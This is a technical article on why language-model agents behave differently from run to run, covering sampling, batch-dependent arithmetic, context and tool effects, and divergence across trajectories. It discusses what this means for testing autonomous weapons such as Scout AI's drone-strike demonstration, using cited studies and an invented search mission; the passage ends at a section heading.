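# Run-to-run divergence of language-model agents and the testing of weapons

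## Language-model agents in uncrewed weapons and what a weapons test assumes

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers and search the web. In February 2026 an American company published a video of agents directing a ground vehicle and several drones in a strike on a truck.

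Run-to-run divergence means that the same agent, given the same instructions and starting conditions, can act differently from one run to the next. This matters more to a military than to a customer-service department, because a military decides whether to field a weapon partly on how it performed in tests. Those results are less useful if the weapon may act differently on its next flight.

### The agent loop

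Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, treat an agent as a machine that passes from one state to the next. The state, S, is the information the agent has at a given moment. It has five parts: the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the tools the agent may use, and the condition of the world outside (the clock, files, databases, other people). One round of the loop then goes like this:

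1. The program turns the relevant parts of S into a text and passes it to the model.
2. The model produces an output, Y, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces, about a word or part of one.
3. The program reads an action out of that text: A = Parse(Y). The action may be a database query, a change to some code or an order to a vehicle.
4. Something outside the agent carries out the action, and an observation, O, comes back. O depends on the action and also on the condition of the environment at that moment.
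5. The program uses the output, the action and the observation to update the state. The result is a new state, S′, and the next round begins.

In short: S → Y → A → O → S′.

The last arrow matters most here because, from the second round on, the model works from a text that its own earlier outputs helped to shape, so a change in one round can carry into the next. The change can start in step 2, where many programs pick tokens by a pseudo-random draw and small numerical differences in the hardware can shift the odds. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it first checks the account, and in a third it recommends handing the case to a human. Two outputs can also differ only in wording and parse into the same action. The tutorial therefore separates differences in text from differences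 in what the agent does, which are the only ones that change how an aircraft moves.

A run is one execution of an agent from a given start to its end. A trajectory is the complete, ordered record of every model output, action and observation in one run. Two runs can therefore both succeed but have quite different trajectories.

### A demonstration strike in California

Until recently, autonomous military systems relied largely on mission plans that engineers wrote in advance as if-then branches, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. A tester can at least read such a plan and list its branches. The Fury Orchestrator from Scout AI (2026) instead works from a commander's order in ordinary language. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives the example "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation."

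According to Scout AI's account of February 18, 2026, the commander states the aim of the mission, and Fury drafts a plan and submits it for approval. Fury then assigns each vehicle a task and generates instructions in JSON, a structured text format that the vehicle's existing control software can read. It receives video and position data and revises the plan as the situation changes. The mission ends with a damage assessment. This is the agent loop in which the vehicles are the tools, the JSON instructions are the actions, and the video is part of the observation.

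The company filmed the demonstration on real hardware in Central California, with one ground vehicle and several drones. NextGenDefense, working from the company's footage, describes more than one ground vehicle. In its account, drones left the vehicles to look for the target, then one attacked it while another kept watch and generated a report. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, by Jacobs, identifies the target as an unarmed truck and gives the sizes of the models, drawing on an interview the company's chief executive gave to Wired. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) planned the mission and delegated it to models of around 10 billion on the ground vehicle and the drones. Each smaller model worked as an agent and issued commands to the software that drives or flies the machine. Several agent loops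 were therefore running at once, and what one agent did could become part of what another observed.

How much a person controlled is less clear. In February, Scout AI described "a human operator in the loop for supervision", in addition to the commander's approval of the plan. In its April funding announcement, Scout AI called its public demonstration a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". Jacobs reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. These accounts are consistent if the commander approved a plan and then watched, but the February release does not specify whether anyone had to approve the detonation itself.

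Scout AI did not publish the number of attempts or a success rate, and it did not state whether a second run from the same start went the same way. A system that nearly always succeeds could be expected to produce a film of one success, but so could a system that succeeds half the time, if the company tried three or four times. The demonstration shows that a company has put language-model agents in charge of real vehicles and a live explosive, but the published material does not show how reliably they do the job.

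The company may well have the records to find out. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that its engineers store time-aligned video, vehicle data and spoken notes from field tests. With the models' outputs added, these records would be close to a full trajectory. There is also some time left for testing. Jacobs reports that the company expects at least another year of development before the system is ready to deploy, and OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war* describes logistics as the first use, with autonomous weapons to follow "soon". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, favors bringing AI into defense but says it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

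### What testers do, and what they take for granted

Test and evaluation is the military process of testing a system and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. The two main kinds are developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers measure performance and look for faults while they can still change the design. US law, as reproduced in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine a weapon's "effectiveness and suitability". The condensed version from the Pentagon's test office, *Title 10 US Code*, adds that the weapon is for use in combat "by typical military users" and that operational testing includes evaluating the results. According to govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until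 its initial operational testing is complete. Pentagon directives set out the detailed procedures.

Any test compares what a system did with what it should have done. Firesmith and Binder (2016) describe the procedure in *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, a talk they prepared at the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University center that the Department of Defense funds. The tester establishes known starting conditions, provides known inputs, and compares the outputs and the end state with the expected ones. This requires control over the conditions, a clear view of the results, and an "oracle", the software tester's word for whatever supplies the right answer, such as a requirements document.

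Many developers, according to Firesmith and Binder, then assume four things:

- They can control the starting conditions and the inputs.
- The system is deterministic, so that the same start and the same inputs always produce the same behavior.
- The oracle gives one correct outcome for a given start and given inputs.
- Tests therefore repeat: the same test always yields the same result.

When these assumptions fail, the resulting bugs are rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce. The two engineers were writing years before language models could run agents, and had in mind processors that do many things at once, large systems made up of other systems, and vehicles whose sensors respond to an uncontrolled environment. Their list still works well as a checklist for an agent.

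The first assumption partly holds. A tester can fix the agent's starting state and, in a simulator, the weather and the position of every truck. But each later input is an observation that depends on what the agent has just done. If two runs diverge in the third round, they can receive different inputs in the fourth, however tightly the tester controls the simulator. On a real test range, wind and light also vary.

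Language-model agents are not deterministic in ordinary use, though engineers can make them more so. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model's output is a deterministic function of its inputs once someone has fixed the model's weights (its learned parameters), the text it receives, the procedure for picking tokens, the numerical environment and the state of the pseudo-random generator. These are many conditions to fix, and they cover only the model's step in the agent's loop. They don't cover changes in a database or the sky since the last run.

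The assumption of one correct outcome would fail even if the software were perfectly repeatable, because "Find the truck" has many good solutions. Two human crews would not fly the same route either. Firesmith and Binder anticipated this, writing that the success criterion in such cases is "a set, not an instance". They advise testers to check general goals about the end state, ignore irrelevant differences along the way, and use statistics where the desired behavior is itself random. This is sound advice for most software, but with a weapon, more of what happens along the way is relevant. If a drone strikes the right truck before anyone has given permission, it has reached the desired end state in an unacceptable way, so the tester also needs rules about how the drone gets there.

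Tests were supposed to be repeatable if the other three assumptions held, but with a language-model agent this no longer follows. When a failure does not recur on the second attempt, the fault that caused it may still be present, and a system that passes may have done so by chance.

Not everything on the list applies to weapons testers. Firesmith and Binder attribute it to developers, and artillery testers know that shells from one gun land in different places. A tester can measure that scatter in meters from an aim point. But an agent's runs may differ in kind, which makes it less obvious what to measure. An aircraft may search the north of an area in one run, go south in another, and turn back early to save fuel in a third.

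### An invented search mission

An invented mission makes the difficulty concrete. It corresponds to no real aircraft or exercise, and its figures are made up.

A language-model agent on board an uncrewed aircraft directs its flight over a search area of 10 by 9 kilometers. The agent has orders to search for a mobile rocket launcher, report its position, and ask permission before taking any further step. The aircraft has enough fuel to spend 60 minutes in the area at 90 kilometers an hour, and its camera sees a strip 500 meters wide. It can therefore cover at most 45 of the 90 square kilometers, so the agent has to choose which half to search.

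Testers would call this a scenario once they had filled in the remaining details. A scenario is one fully specified set of starting and environmental conditions for a test, including the launcher's position, the other vehicles nearby, the wind, the visibility, the fuel on board and the exact text of the order. The configuration is what stays fixed about the system itself, namely the weights, the prompt, the settings for picking tokens, the software and the hardware.

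In the loop, the order is the goal, and the tools are five commands: fly to a point, aim the camera, send a report, request permission, and return to base. In the first round, the agent might send the aircraft along a road on the southern edge, since launchers need roads, or it might just as well start with the woods in the northeast, since crews hide launchers under trees. An instructor would not mark either choice as a mistake. But an aircraft that searches the road first has less fuel left for the woods, so if the launcher is under the trees, only the aircraft that started there may find it.

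Several endings of this invented mission would count as correct. The agent could find the launcher, report it, ask permission and wait for the answer, or it could find nothing, report which half of the box it has searched, and bring the aircraft home. It would clearly be wrong for the agent to report a fuel truck as a launcher, let the aircraft run out of fuel, or go beyond reporting without permission.

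Suppose a tester flies the same scenario twice, with nothing changed, and gets the first ending once and the second ending once. Both flights pass. The commander using the aircraft would still want to know how often each ending occurs, and whether the agent skips the request for permission in one flight out of fifty. Two passes give very little information about that. The tester would have to describe the full distribution of the agent's behavior from this starting point, then do the same for others, with the launcher somewhere else and the weather worse. Can a test do that well enough for someone to rely on the answer?

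## Why identical starts give different outputs

The tester in the invented mission changed nothing between the two flights, but the agent found the launcher on only one of them. The difference could have started at several points in the loop. Hydari and Iqbal describe five layers where a difference can start and a sixth that covers the consequences for the organization using the agent.

| Layer | What can differ between two runs | What someone must hold constant to prevent it |
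|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The token that the program draws | The model, its input text, the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator |
| Model computation and serving | The probabilities of the tokens, usually by a little | Numerical routines, precision, software version and batching |
| Context construction | The text that the program passes to the model | Retrieved documents, memory, instructions and the list of tools |
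| Parsing and retries | The action that the program reads from the output | The parser, its validation rules and the timing |
| Tools and environment | The observation that comes back | Tool results, through recordings or a simulation |

### Drawing a token

Before each token, the model gives a score, z, to every candidate in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

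p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of candidate i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates.

Suppose only two candidates matter in the first round of the invented mission, "road" with a score of 2.0 and "woods" with 1.5. At a temperature of 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.5) is 4.48, so "road" gets 7.39 / 11.87, or 62%, and "woods" gets 38%. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles both scores, which widens the gap between them and changes the split to 73% and 27%.

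The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.62 sends the aircraft to the road and a higher one sends it to the woods. Two independent flights would make the same choice only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), compared with 50% if each choice were a coin toss. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the rate of agreement to 61%.

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs treat this setting as a special case and take the top-scoring token. The aircraft would then always start with the road. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model that always takes the likeliest next token can become repetitive.

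The other way to make sampling repeatable is to fix the seed. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the first number is 0.70, then at a temperature of 1 the agent picks the woods on every flight. The seed fixes only the draws, so a change in temperature can still change the choice. If an engineer lowers the temperature to 0.5, the border between the two candidates moves from 0.62 to 0.73, and the same draw of 0.70 sends the aircraft to the road. Runs can also diverge if one makes an extra draw, because every later draw in that run then comes from a different place in the sequence.

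Hydari and Iqbal explain that a standard network applies the same layers in the same order every time, without branching into random paths. The variation usually comes from the random drawing of tokens. Some models write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and so make more draws.

If sampling were the only cause, a temperature of 0 would make every run of the model identical. In practice it often doesn't.

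### Rounding and the size of the batch

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1234 to 1230 after each addition and ends with 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

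*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. A short program added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

This explains how a result can vary, but not why the order would change from one run to the next. People often blame the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large models, since it has many cores that work in parallel and may finish in any order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is the wrong explanation for language models. When its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. The calculation that produces a token normally contains no step that depends on which core finishes first. It does depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The mechanism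 works like this:

1. A server with many users collects the requests that are waiting at a given moment into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on the traffic, which an individual user can't see.
2. For each request, the GPU has to work out a great many long sums.
3. With a large batch there are enough sums to occupy every core, so each core can work through whole sums by itself.
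4. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do. The software then splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial totals at the end.
5. The computer now rounds at different points in the sum, so the total can differ in its last digits even though the request is the same.
6. The small differences carry through the rest of the network to the scores. If "road" has 2.0001 and "woods" has 2.0000, a shift of 0.0002 is enough to put "woods" ahead, and at a temperature of 0 the program takes it.
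7. That token becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one, so everything after it may differ too.

Besides affecting how the sums are split, a small batch may lead the software to choose a different chip instruction, which adds numbers in a different order. Hydari and Iqbal mention that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the routing can also depend on what else is in the batch.

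When "road" leads by 0.5, as in the earlier example, a shift of 0.0002 does not change which word is chosen at a temperature of 0. At a higher temperature with a fixed seed, the shift slightly moves the border between the two candidates, and the choice changes only if the random draw falls between the old border and the new one. Two runs should therefore produce identical text for long stretches, with an occasional fork.

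*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports roughly this pattern in 1,000 responses generated from one prompt with identical seeds. When the responses were arranged in a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge, about 95% of the points had a single continuation and about 5% forked in two. *Break Step* (2026) gives a similar figure for pairs of whole outputs from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In version 0.10.2, 95% of the pairs with the same seed were identical to the last byte, and the rest diverged late because of batch effects. In the older version 0.5.4, all 64 repeated requests returned the same set of outputs. How well a seed works can therefore depend on the software version, so the description of a configuration should include it.

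### A thousand requests about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There is no sampling at that temperature, so the 1,000 answers should have been the same.

The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 as "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 versions, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72. The test used one prompt and one model, so 80 in 1,000 is not a general rate, but it shows that a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers on an ordinary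 server.

To remedy this, the company made the calculation batch-invariant, meaning that the additions for one request happen in the same order however many requests share the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide up the work the same way for every batch size. This made the multiplication about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, took more work. To process 1,000 earlier tokens, the software might normally cut the sum into four pieces of 250, but the number of pieces depends on how much work the cores have. The batch-invariant version instead fixes the piece size at 256, so the sum is always cut into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the chip is doing. With these changes, all 1,000 answers came out identical.

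The company measured how much determinism slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one GPU to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention routine took 42, about 60% longer than standard vLLM. The engineers had not put much effort into optimizing the deterministic code.

### What repeatable inference costs in 2026

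The inference engines vLLM and SGLang, which are programs that run trained models, have since adopted the batch-invariant approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026). vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, explains that an operator can turn it on with a single setting. An earlier version of the page listed an NVIDIA H-series or B-series chip as a requirement. The later version also covers older NVIDIA chips and some hardware from AMD and Intel.

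The built-in deterministic modes are still slow. *LLM-42* reports that when one request in a batch on a shared server needs a deterministic answer, every other request has to go through the slower routines too. In its test, this cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled latency, the time a user waits. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report slowdowns of 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang.

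Newer methods keep most of the fast routines and control the conditions under which they run. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to control the shape of the batch, so that other people's requests no longer affect the result. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant inference, with the largest gains on busy servers where every user wants deterministic answers. *BlockLock* also fixes the shape of the batch, and its latency was only 5.4% to 6.9% higher than that of standard vLLM. In *Detent*, Xin and colleagues hold constant the few batch-dependent values that an engine uses to choose its routines. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.

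The developers made these measurements themselves, on models and workloads they chose. If the results hold up elsewhere, repeatable arithmetic on a shared server would increase waiting time by roughly 4% to 17%, and speed would no longer be much of a reason to avoid it. Whether it is worth having for a weapons tester depends on more than the added wait.

### Replaying a request on someone else's server

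Someone who rents a model over the internet usually can't choose how the provider runs it. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. In their method, a language model writes a program that simulates a small world, such as one where a gripper picks up numbered blocks and stacks them. They sent one request for such a program 50 times through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Every byte of the request, including the seed, was the same each time.

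The first three replies contained three different programs. Of the 50 programs, 18 (36%) matched the real rules of the block world in all 423,360 combinations of situation and action. If the seed had fixed the output, either all 50 would have been right or none. The replies differed in more than wording, since a planner that used one of the wrong programs could choose the wrong moves. When Six and colleagues varied the seed on purpose, 14 of 25 programs (56%) were exactly right. With so few replies, the difference in percentages could easily be chance.

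Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, compared a rented model with a server they controlled. On the rented model, they repeated requests with the same seed at a temperature of 1, and none of the four calls they could compare returned the same output. On their own server, all 34 calls and both complete episodes matched bit for bit.

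Four calls is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that companies that offer a seed may promise only to try to reproduce outputs, because the machines behind the service can change. Neither set of replays separates the effect of batch size from other possible causes, such as a different machine. The results still suggest that control over the server makes a large practical difference.

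### The rest of the loop

If an engineer fixes the seed and makes the arithmetic repeatable, the same text always gives the same output. The agent can still behave differently between runs, because it may not receive the same text.

If the program puts the time, the aircraft's position or the fuel reading into the model's input, two flights will rarely give the model the same input. In the invented mission, the third round's input might list the remaining fuel as 57.9 minutes on one flight and 58.0 on the other. A human navigator would ignore the difference, but the model receives different tokens, which may shift the scores by far more than a rounding error would. The seed can't prevent this, since it fixes the draw but not the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that testers save the complete input and replay it, because otherwise they have not repeated the same model call.

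Runs can next diverge when the program reads an action out of the model's output. If the output is missing a bracket or contains a command that doesn't exist, the program has to reject it, repair it or ask again. A new attempt uses extra random draws, so the rest of the run uses different draws from a run that needed no second attempt. Time limits can also make runs diverge, even when the model makes no error. Suppose the invented aircraft's software keeps circling unless the model answers within two seconds. If the model takes 1.9 seconds on one flight and 2.1 on the next, the aircraft follows the model's order on the first flight and circles on the second, even if the model wrote the same tokens both times.

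The result of an action also depends on the outside world. A database may have a new entry, a radio link may drop, or a cloud may cover the woods. Tools can also fail at random, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that this can make a replay differ from the original run even without a language model. They ran a fixed script in a benchmark for agents, with the tools set to fail on 5% or 20% of calls. They saved 24 situations partway through, restored each one with the original seed, and let the script continue. At the lower failure rate, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at the higher rate 20 did.

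The saved files were identical down to the byte, but they left out how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. The restored runs started the sequence from the beginning and therefore encountered different tool failures. Five copies restored from the same file always matched one another, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay worked. Once the researchers also saved the position in the sequence, every restored run matched the original.

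All of these runs ended with the same result because the script kept trying until the tools worked. An aircraft can't retry as many times, since each attempt uses time and fuel.

### A model alone on an aircraft

The measurements of batch effects come from servers, and a model that runs on board an aircraft may work under simpler conditions. If a single agent sends one request at a time, each batch contains only that request, and no outside traffic can change the order of the additions. On Thinking Machines Lab's account, the same input on the same chip with the same software should then give the same result, so a temperature of 0 or a fixed seed would make the output repeatable. This is an inference from how the software works, as neither Thinking Machines Lab nor Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a model on a vehicle. The closest evidence is the 34 matching calls on a server under the researchers'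 own control.

Some numerical differences could return even when the models run on board. In Scout AI's demonstration, a large planning model delegated work to smaller models on the vehicles. If several of those agents sent requests to one model at the same moment, its batch would vary, as it does on any other server. Thinking Machines Lab also found that the order of the additions can depend on whether the engine processes a long text whole or in parts, and on how much of the text it already has in memory. Its engineers promise identical results only on the same hardware and software. Two aircraft of the same type but with different chips could therefore behave differently from each other, even if each repeated its own behavior exactly.

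Timing and sensor effects would remain in any case, though this too is inferred, not measured. The invented aircraft flies at 90 kilometers an hour, or 25 meters a second. If its computer runs hot on the second flight and the model answers half a second later, the next camera image is taken 12.5 meters further along. A launcher that was visible between two trees in the first image may be behind a trunk in the second. The agent then works from a different observation, even though its weights, seed and batch size are the same. In a simulator, the tester can prevent this by stopping the clock while the model computes, but a real aircraft keeps moving.

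## How a small difference becomes a different mission

If a tree trunk hides the launcher in one camera image, the agent may request another image a second later, find the launcher and carry on as it would have otherwise. It may instead send the aircraft to the next patch of woods, and then every later image shows a different place than it would have.

### The divergence point

The divergence point is the first place where two trajectories from the same start differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, define it for tokens. If t_k^i is the k-th token in the record of run i, and t_k^j the k-th token in the record of run j, then

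τ_div(i, j) = min{k : t_k^i ≠ t_k^j}

In other words, a reader goes through the two records side by side and stops at the first token that doesn't match.

After the divergence point, each run continues a different text, so the probabilities of later tokens differ too. Suppose in the invented mission the model's reasoning starts with "Launchers need" in one run and "Crews hide" in the other. "Roads" is a likely continuation of the first phrase, and "under trees" of the second. A few sentences later, the first run produces a command to fly along the southern road, and the second produces a command to fly to the woods.

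Until this point the runs have differed only in text. Now the aircraft turns in a different direction in each run, and its camera takes different images. Those images go into the model's input for the next round, so repeatable arithmetic can't make the runs match again.

Many divergence points do not change the agent's command. Two runs that begin "I'll start with the road" and "The road comes first" differ from the first token, but both can lead to the same command. Runs differ at the action level only when their commands differ.

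### Sixty thousand attempts to fix software

The KTH researchers tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. The researchers combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, the programs that run the agent loop and supply its tools. They tested each of the six combinations at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, giving twelve settings. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each setting, producing 60,000 trajectories.

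Within a setting, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation of the scores was higher at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four of the six combinations and the same in the other two. For DeepSWE-preview with the researchers' own scaffold, nano-agent, temperature 0 lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the standard deviation at 1.0 point.

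Each score is an average over 500 tasks, so tasks that change from failure to success partly cancel out those that change the other way. Scores can therefore differ by only a few points even when many individual outcomes change. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. A weapons tester who repeats a single scenario would see every change of outcome, because there are no other tasks to average over.

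The runs diverged almost at once, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 delayed the first difference by a sentence or two. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median divergence point was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold, the medians were tokens 9 and 32.

Bjarnason and colleagues follow one such difference from the first differing token to the result. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to a part of Django, a program for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." The first run then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which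 broke the program. The second looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

In this case, a change of wording came before opposite outcomes, but a single pair of runs isn't enough to establish that it caused them. Either run might have gone the other way at a later step. To find out, someone would have to resume both runs from token 94 many times and compare how often each succeeded.

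The median first-token divergence of 5 also doesn't show when the agents began to act differently, or whether they reached the same outcome anyway. It measures only where their wording first differed, and that difference may not change what the agent does.

### Different words and different actions

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the consistency of agents' words and actions separately. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up the sender and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to start with the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them (search terms, dates, message texts) scored 0.69. The final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases.

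Runs that agreed closely on the tools were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for runs that agreed less. Differences in the tools' arguments were not significantly linked to success, and many were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

This last result would not carry over to the invented aircraft. Its agent has a single command for flying to a point, with the coordinates as an argument. Flying to the road and flying to the woods would therefore count as calls to the same tool with different arguments, although no other choice in the mission matters as much. Anyone comparing runs of a weapon has to decide when different arguments count as different actions. For positions, that means setting a distance beyond which two destinations count as different.

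How often the actions themselves differ depends on the model and the task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that require facts from several encyclopedia articles. Over ten runs per question at a temperature of 0.7, the models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. In a smaller test at temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions in all five runs of every question, while Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 sequences. These questions took only about five steps.

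On longer tasks, runs agreed less often, even at temperature 0. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) let an agent work on a SWE-bench task for up to 50 steps. She then restored the computer to its state 30% or 70% of the way through, gave the same model the same history and let it continue. With a 4-billion-parameter model, at least 90% of the continuations contained a command that differed from the original run. With a 14-billion-parameter model, about half did. The two models also used different compressed number formats, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of format.

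The outcome did not change in any of 359 such continuations. This is not reassuring, because the agents solved only between 0% and 3% of the tasks, so there were almost no successes that could have become failures. Gonuguntla also compared commands character by character, so some of the differences were probably harmless.

### When a difference affects success

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied when successful and failed runs begin to differ. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In 515 of 2,286 sets of three runs (22.5%), the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference within such a set.

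For each task, Lee defined the canonical path as the unordered set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the set. If the set contains three tools and a run uses all three plus one other, its adherence is 3/4.

Successful runs had an adherence 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a gap of this size corresponds to a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The gap was not significant at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through a run, was barely significant at 75%, and was clear only at the end. Departures from the path also came in clusters. After one call outside the set, the chance that the next would also be outside it was 22.7 percentage points above the 18.1%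 baseline.

The clustering supports Lee's conclusion that runs fail through gradual drift, but Lee goes too far in claiming that the data rule out a single early mistake. The measure uses only tool names, so it misses an early mistake made with the right tool. In the Django case, both runs called the same tool, a command shell, but gave it different commands. The late gap could also be partly a symptom of failure, if agents that are already stuck start trying unusual tools.

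Lee's own example looks more like an early branch than a drift. One run of the model GLM-4.6 finished its task in six steps. Another made the same choices for five steps, called a different tool at the sixth, then made 32 more calls outside the set and never wrote the required file.

Even so, early behavior is a poor predictor of which runs will fail. In Lee's mixed sets, runs that began with a less common tool succeeded about as often as they failed. Mehta found that agreement between runs at the second step predicted a correct answer little better than chance. A tester who watches only the first few actions will therefore catch many differences between runs but won't learn which ones lead to failure.

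Stronger models were more consistent, but their results still varied between runs. Claude 4.5 Opus failed at least once on 47% of the tasks it solved at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model in the group, did so on 100%. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may well have improved since.

### How long two runs stay together

A simple model shows how small chances of divergence accumulate. Suppose two runs are in the same situation, and q is the probability that they choose different actions at the next decision. If q is the same every time and each decision is independent of the earlier ones, the probability that the runs are still on one branch after K decisions is

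P = (1 − q)^K

With q = 0.05, P is 36% after 20 decisions and 8% after 50. An agent with this q would seem quite consistent. If it had only two options at each decision, it would pick the more likely one about 97% of the time (0.974² + 0.026² ≈ 0.95). For P to be 36% after 50 decisions, q would have to be 0.02.

The general pattern fits Mehta's observation that, for all four models, questions that took more steps also produced a greater number of different action sequences. But the formula's predictions can be far off.

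First, q varies, because some decisions are close calls and others are obvious, and some tasks have many more close calls than others. If q is 0.1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05, but about 50% of the pairs will not have diverged after 50 decisions, whereas the formula gives 8%. Gonuguntla's larger model shows a similar pattern. When it resumed 30% of the way through a run, 5.6% of the continuations differed at the very next action. At that rate, 68% should have diverged within 20 actions and 87% within the maximum of 35, but only 53% ever did.

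The assumption of independence also fails, because Lee's clusters show that what an agent has just done affects what it is likely to do next. Lee measured departures from a common path, which are not the same as disagreements between two runs, so the 22.7 points can't be used directly in the formula. But if two runs have both reached an unusual situation, the next decision is probably less predictable than the last.

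The formula also assumes that runs never rejoin. In practice, one agent may read file A and then file B while another reads them in the opposite order, and both then have the same information. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, therefore lines up two runs wherever they visit the same state, such as the same page with the same filters set. It defines the bifurcation point as the last state they share before they separate. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats two states as similar if they lead to equivalent behavior, a related idea borrowed from the theory of learning machines.

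The numbers can change greatly if separated runs can rejoin. Suppose two runs on the same branch still separate with probability 0.05 at each decision, but separated runs rejoin with probability 0.10. In the long run, they will be in the same state about 67% of the time (0.10 / 0.15). The 8% is the chance that two runs never differ in 50 decisions, and the chance that they end up on the same mission may be much higher.

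Both KTH scaffolds, however, kept the whole history of a run in the model's input. With an agent of that kind, two runs can reach the same web page, or the same point in the sky, by different routes and still have different text in the model's input. They may therefore separate again at the next decision.

### Attempts to keep the runs together

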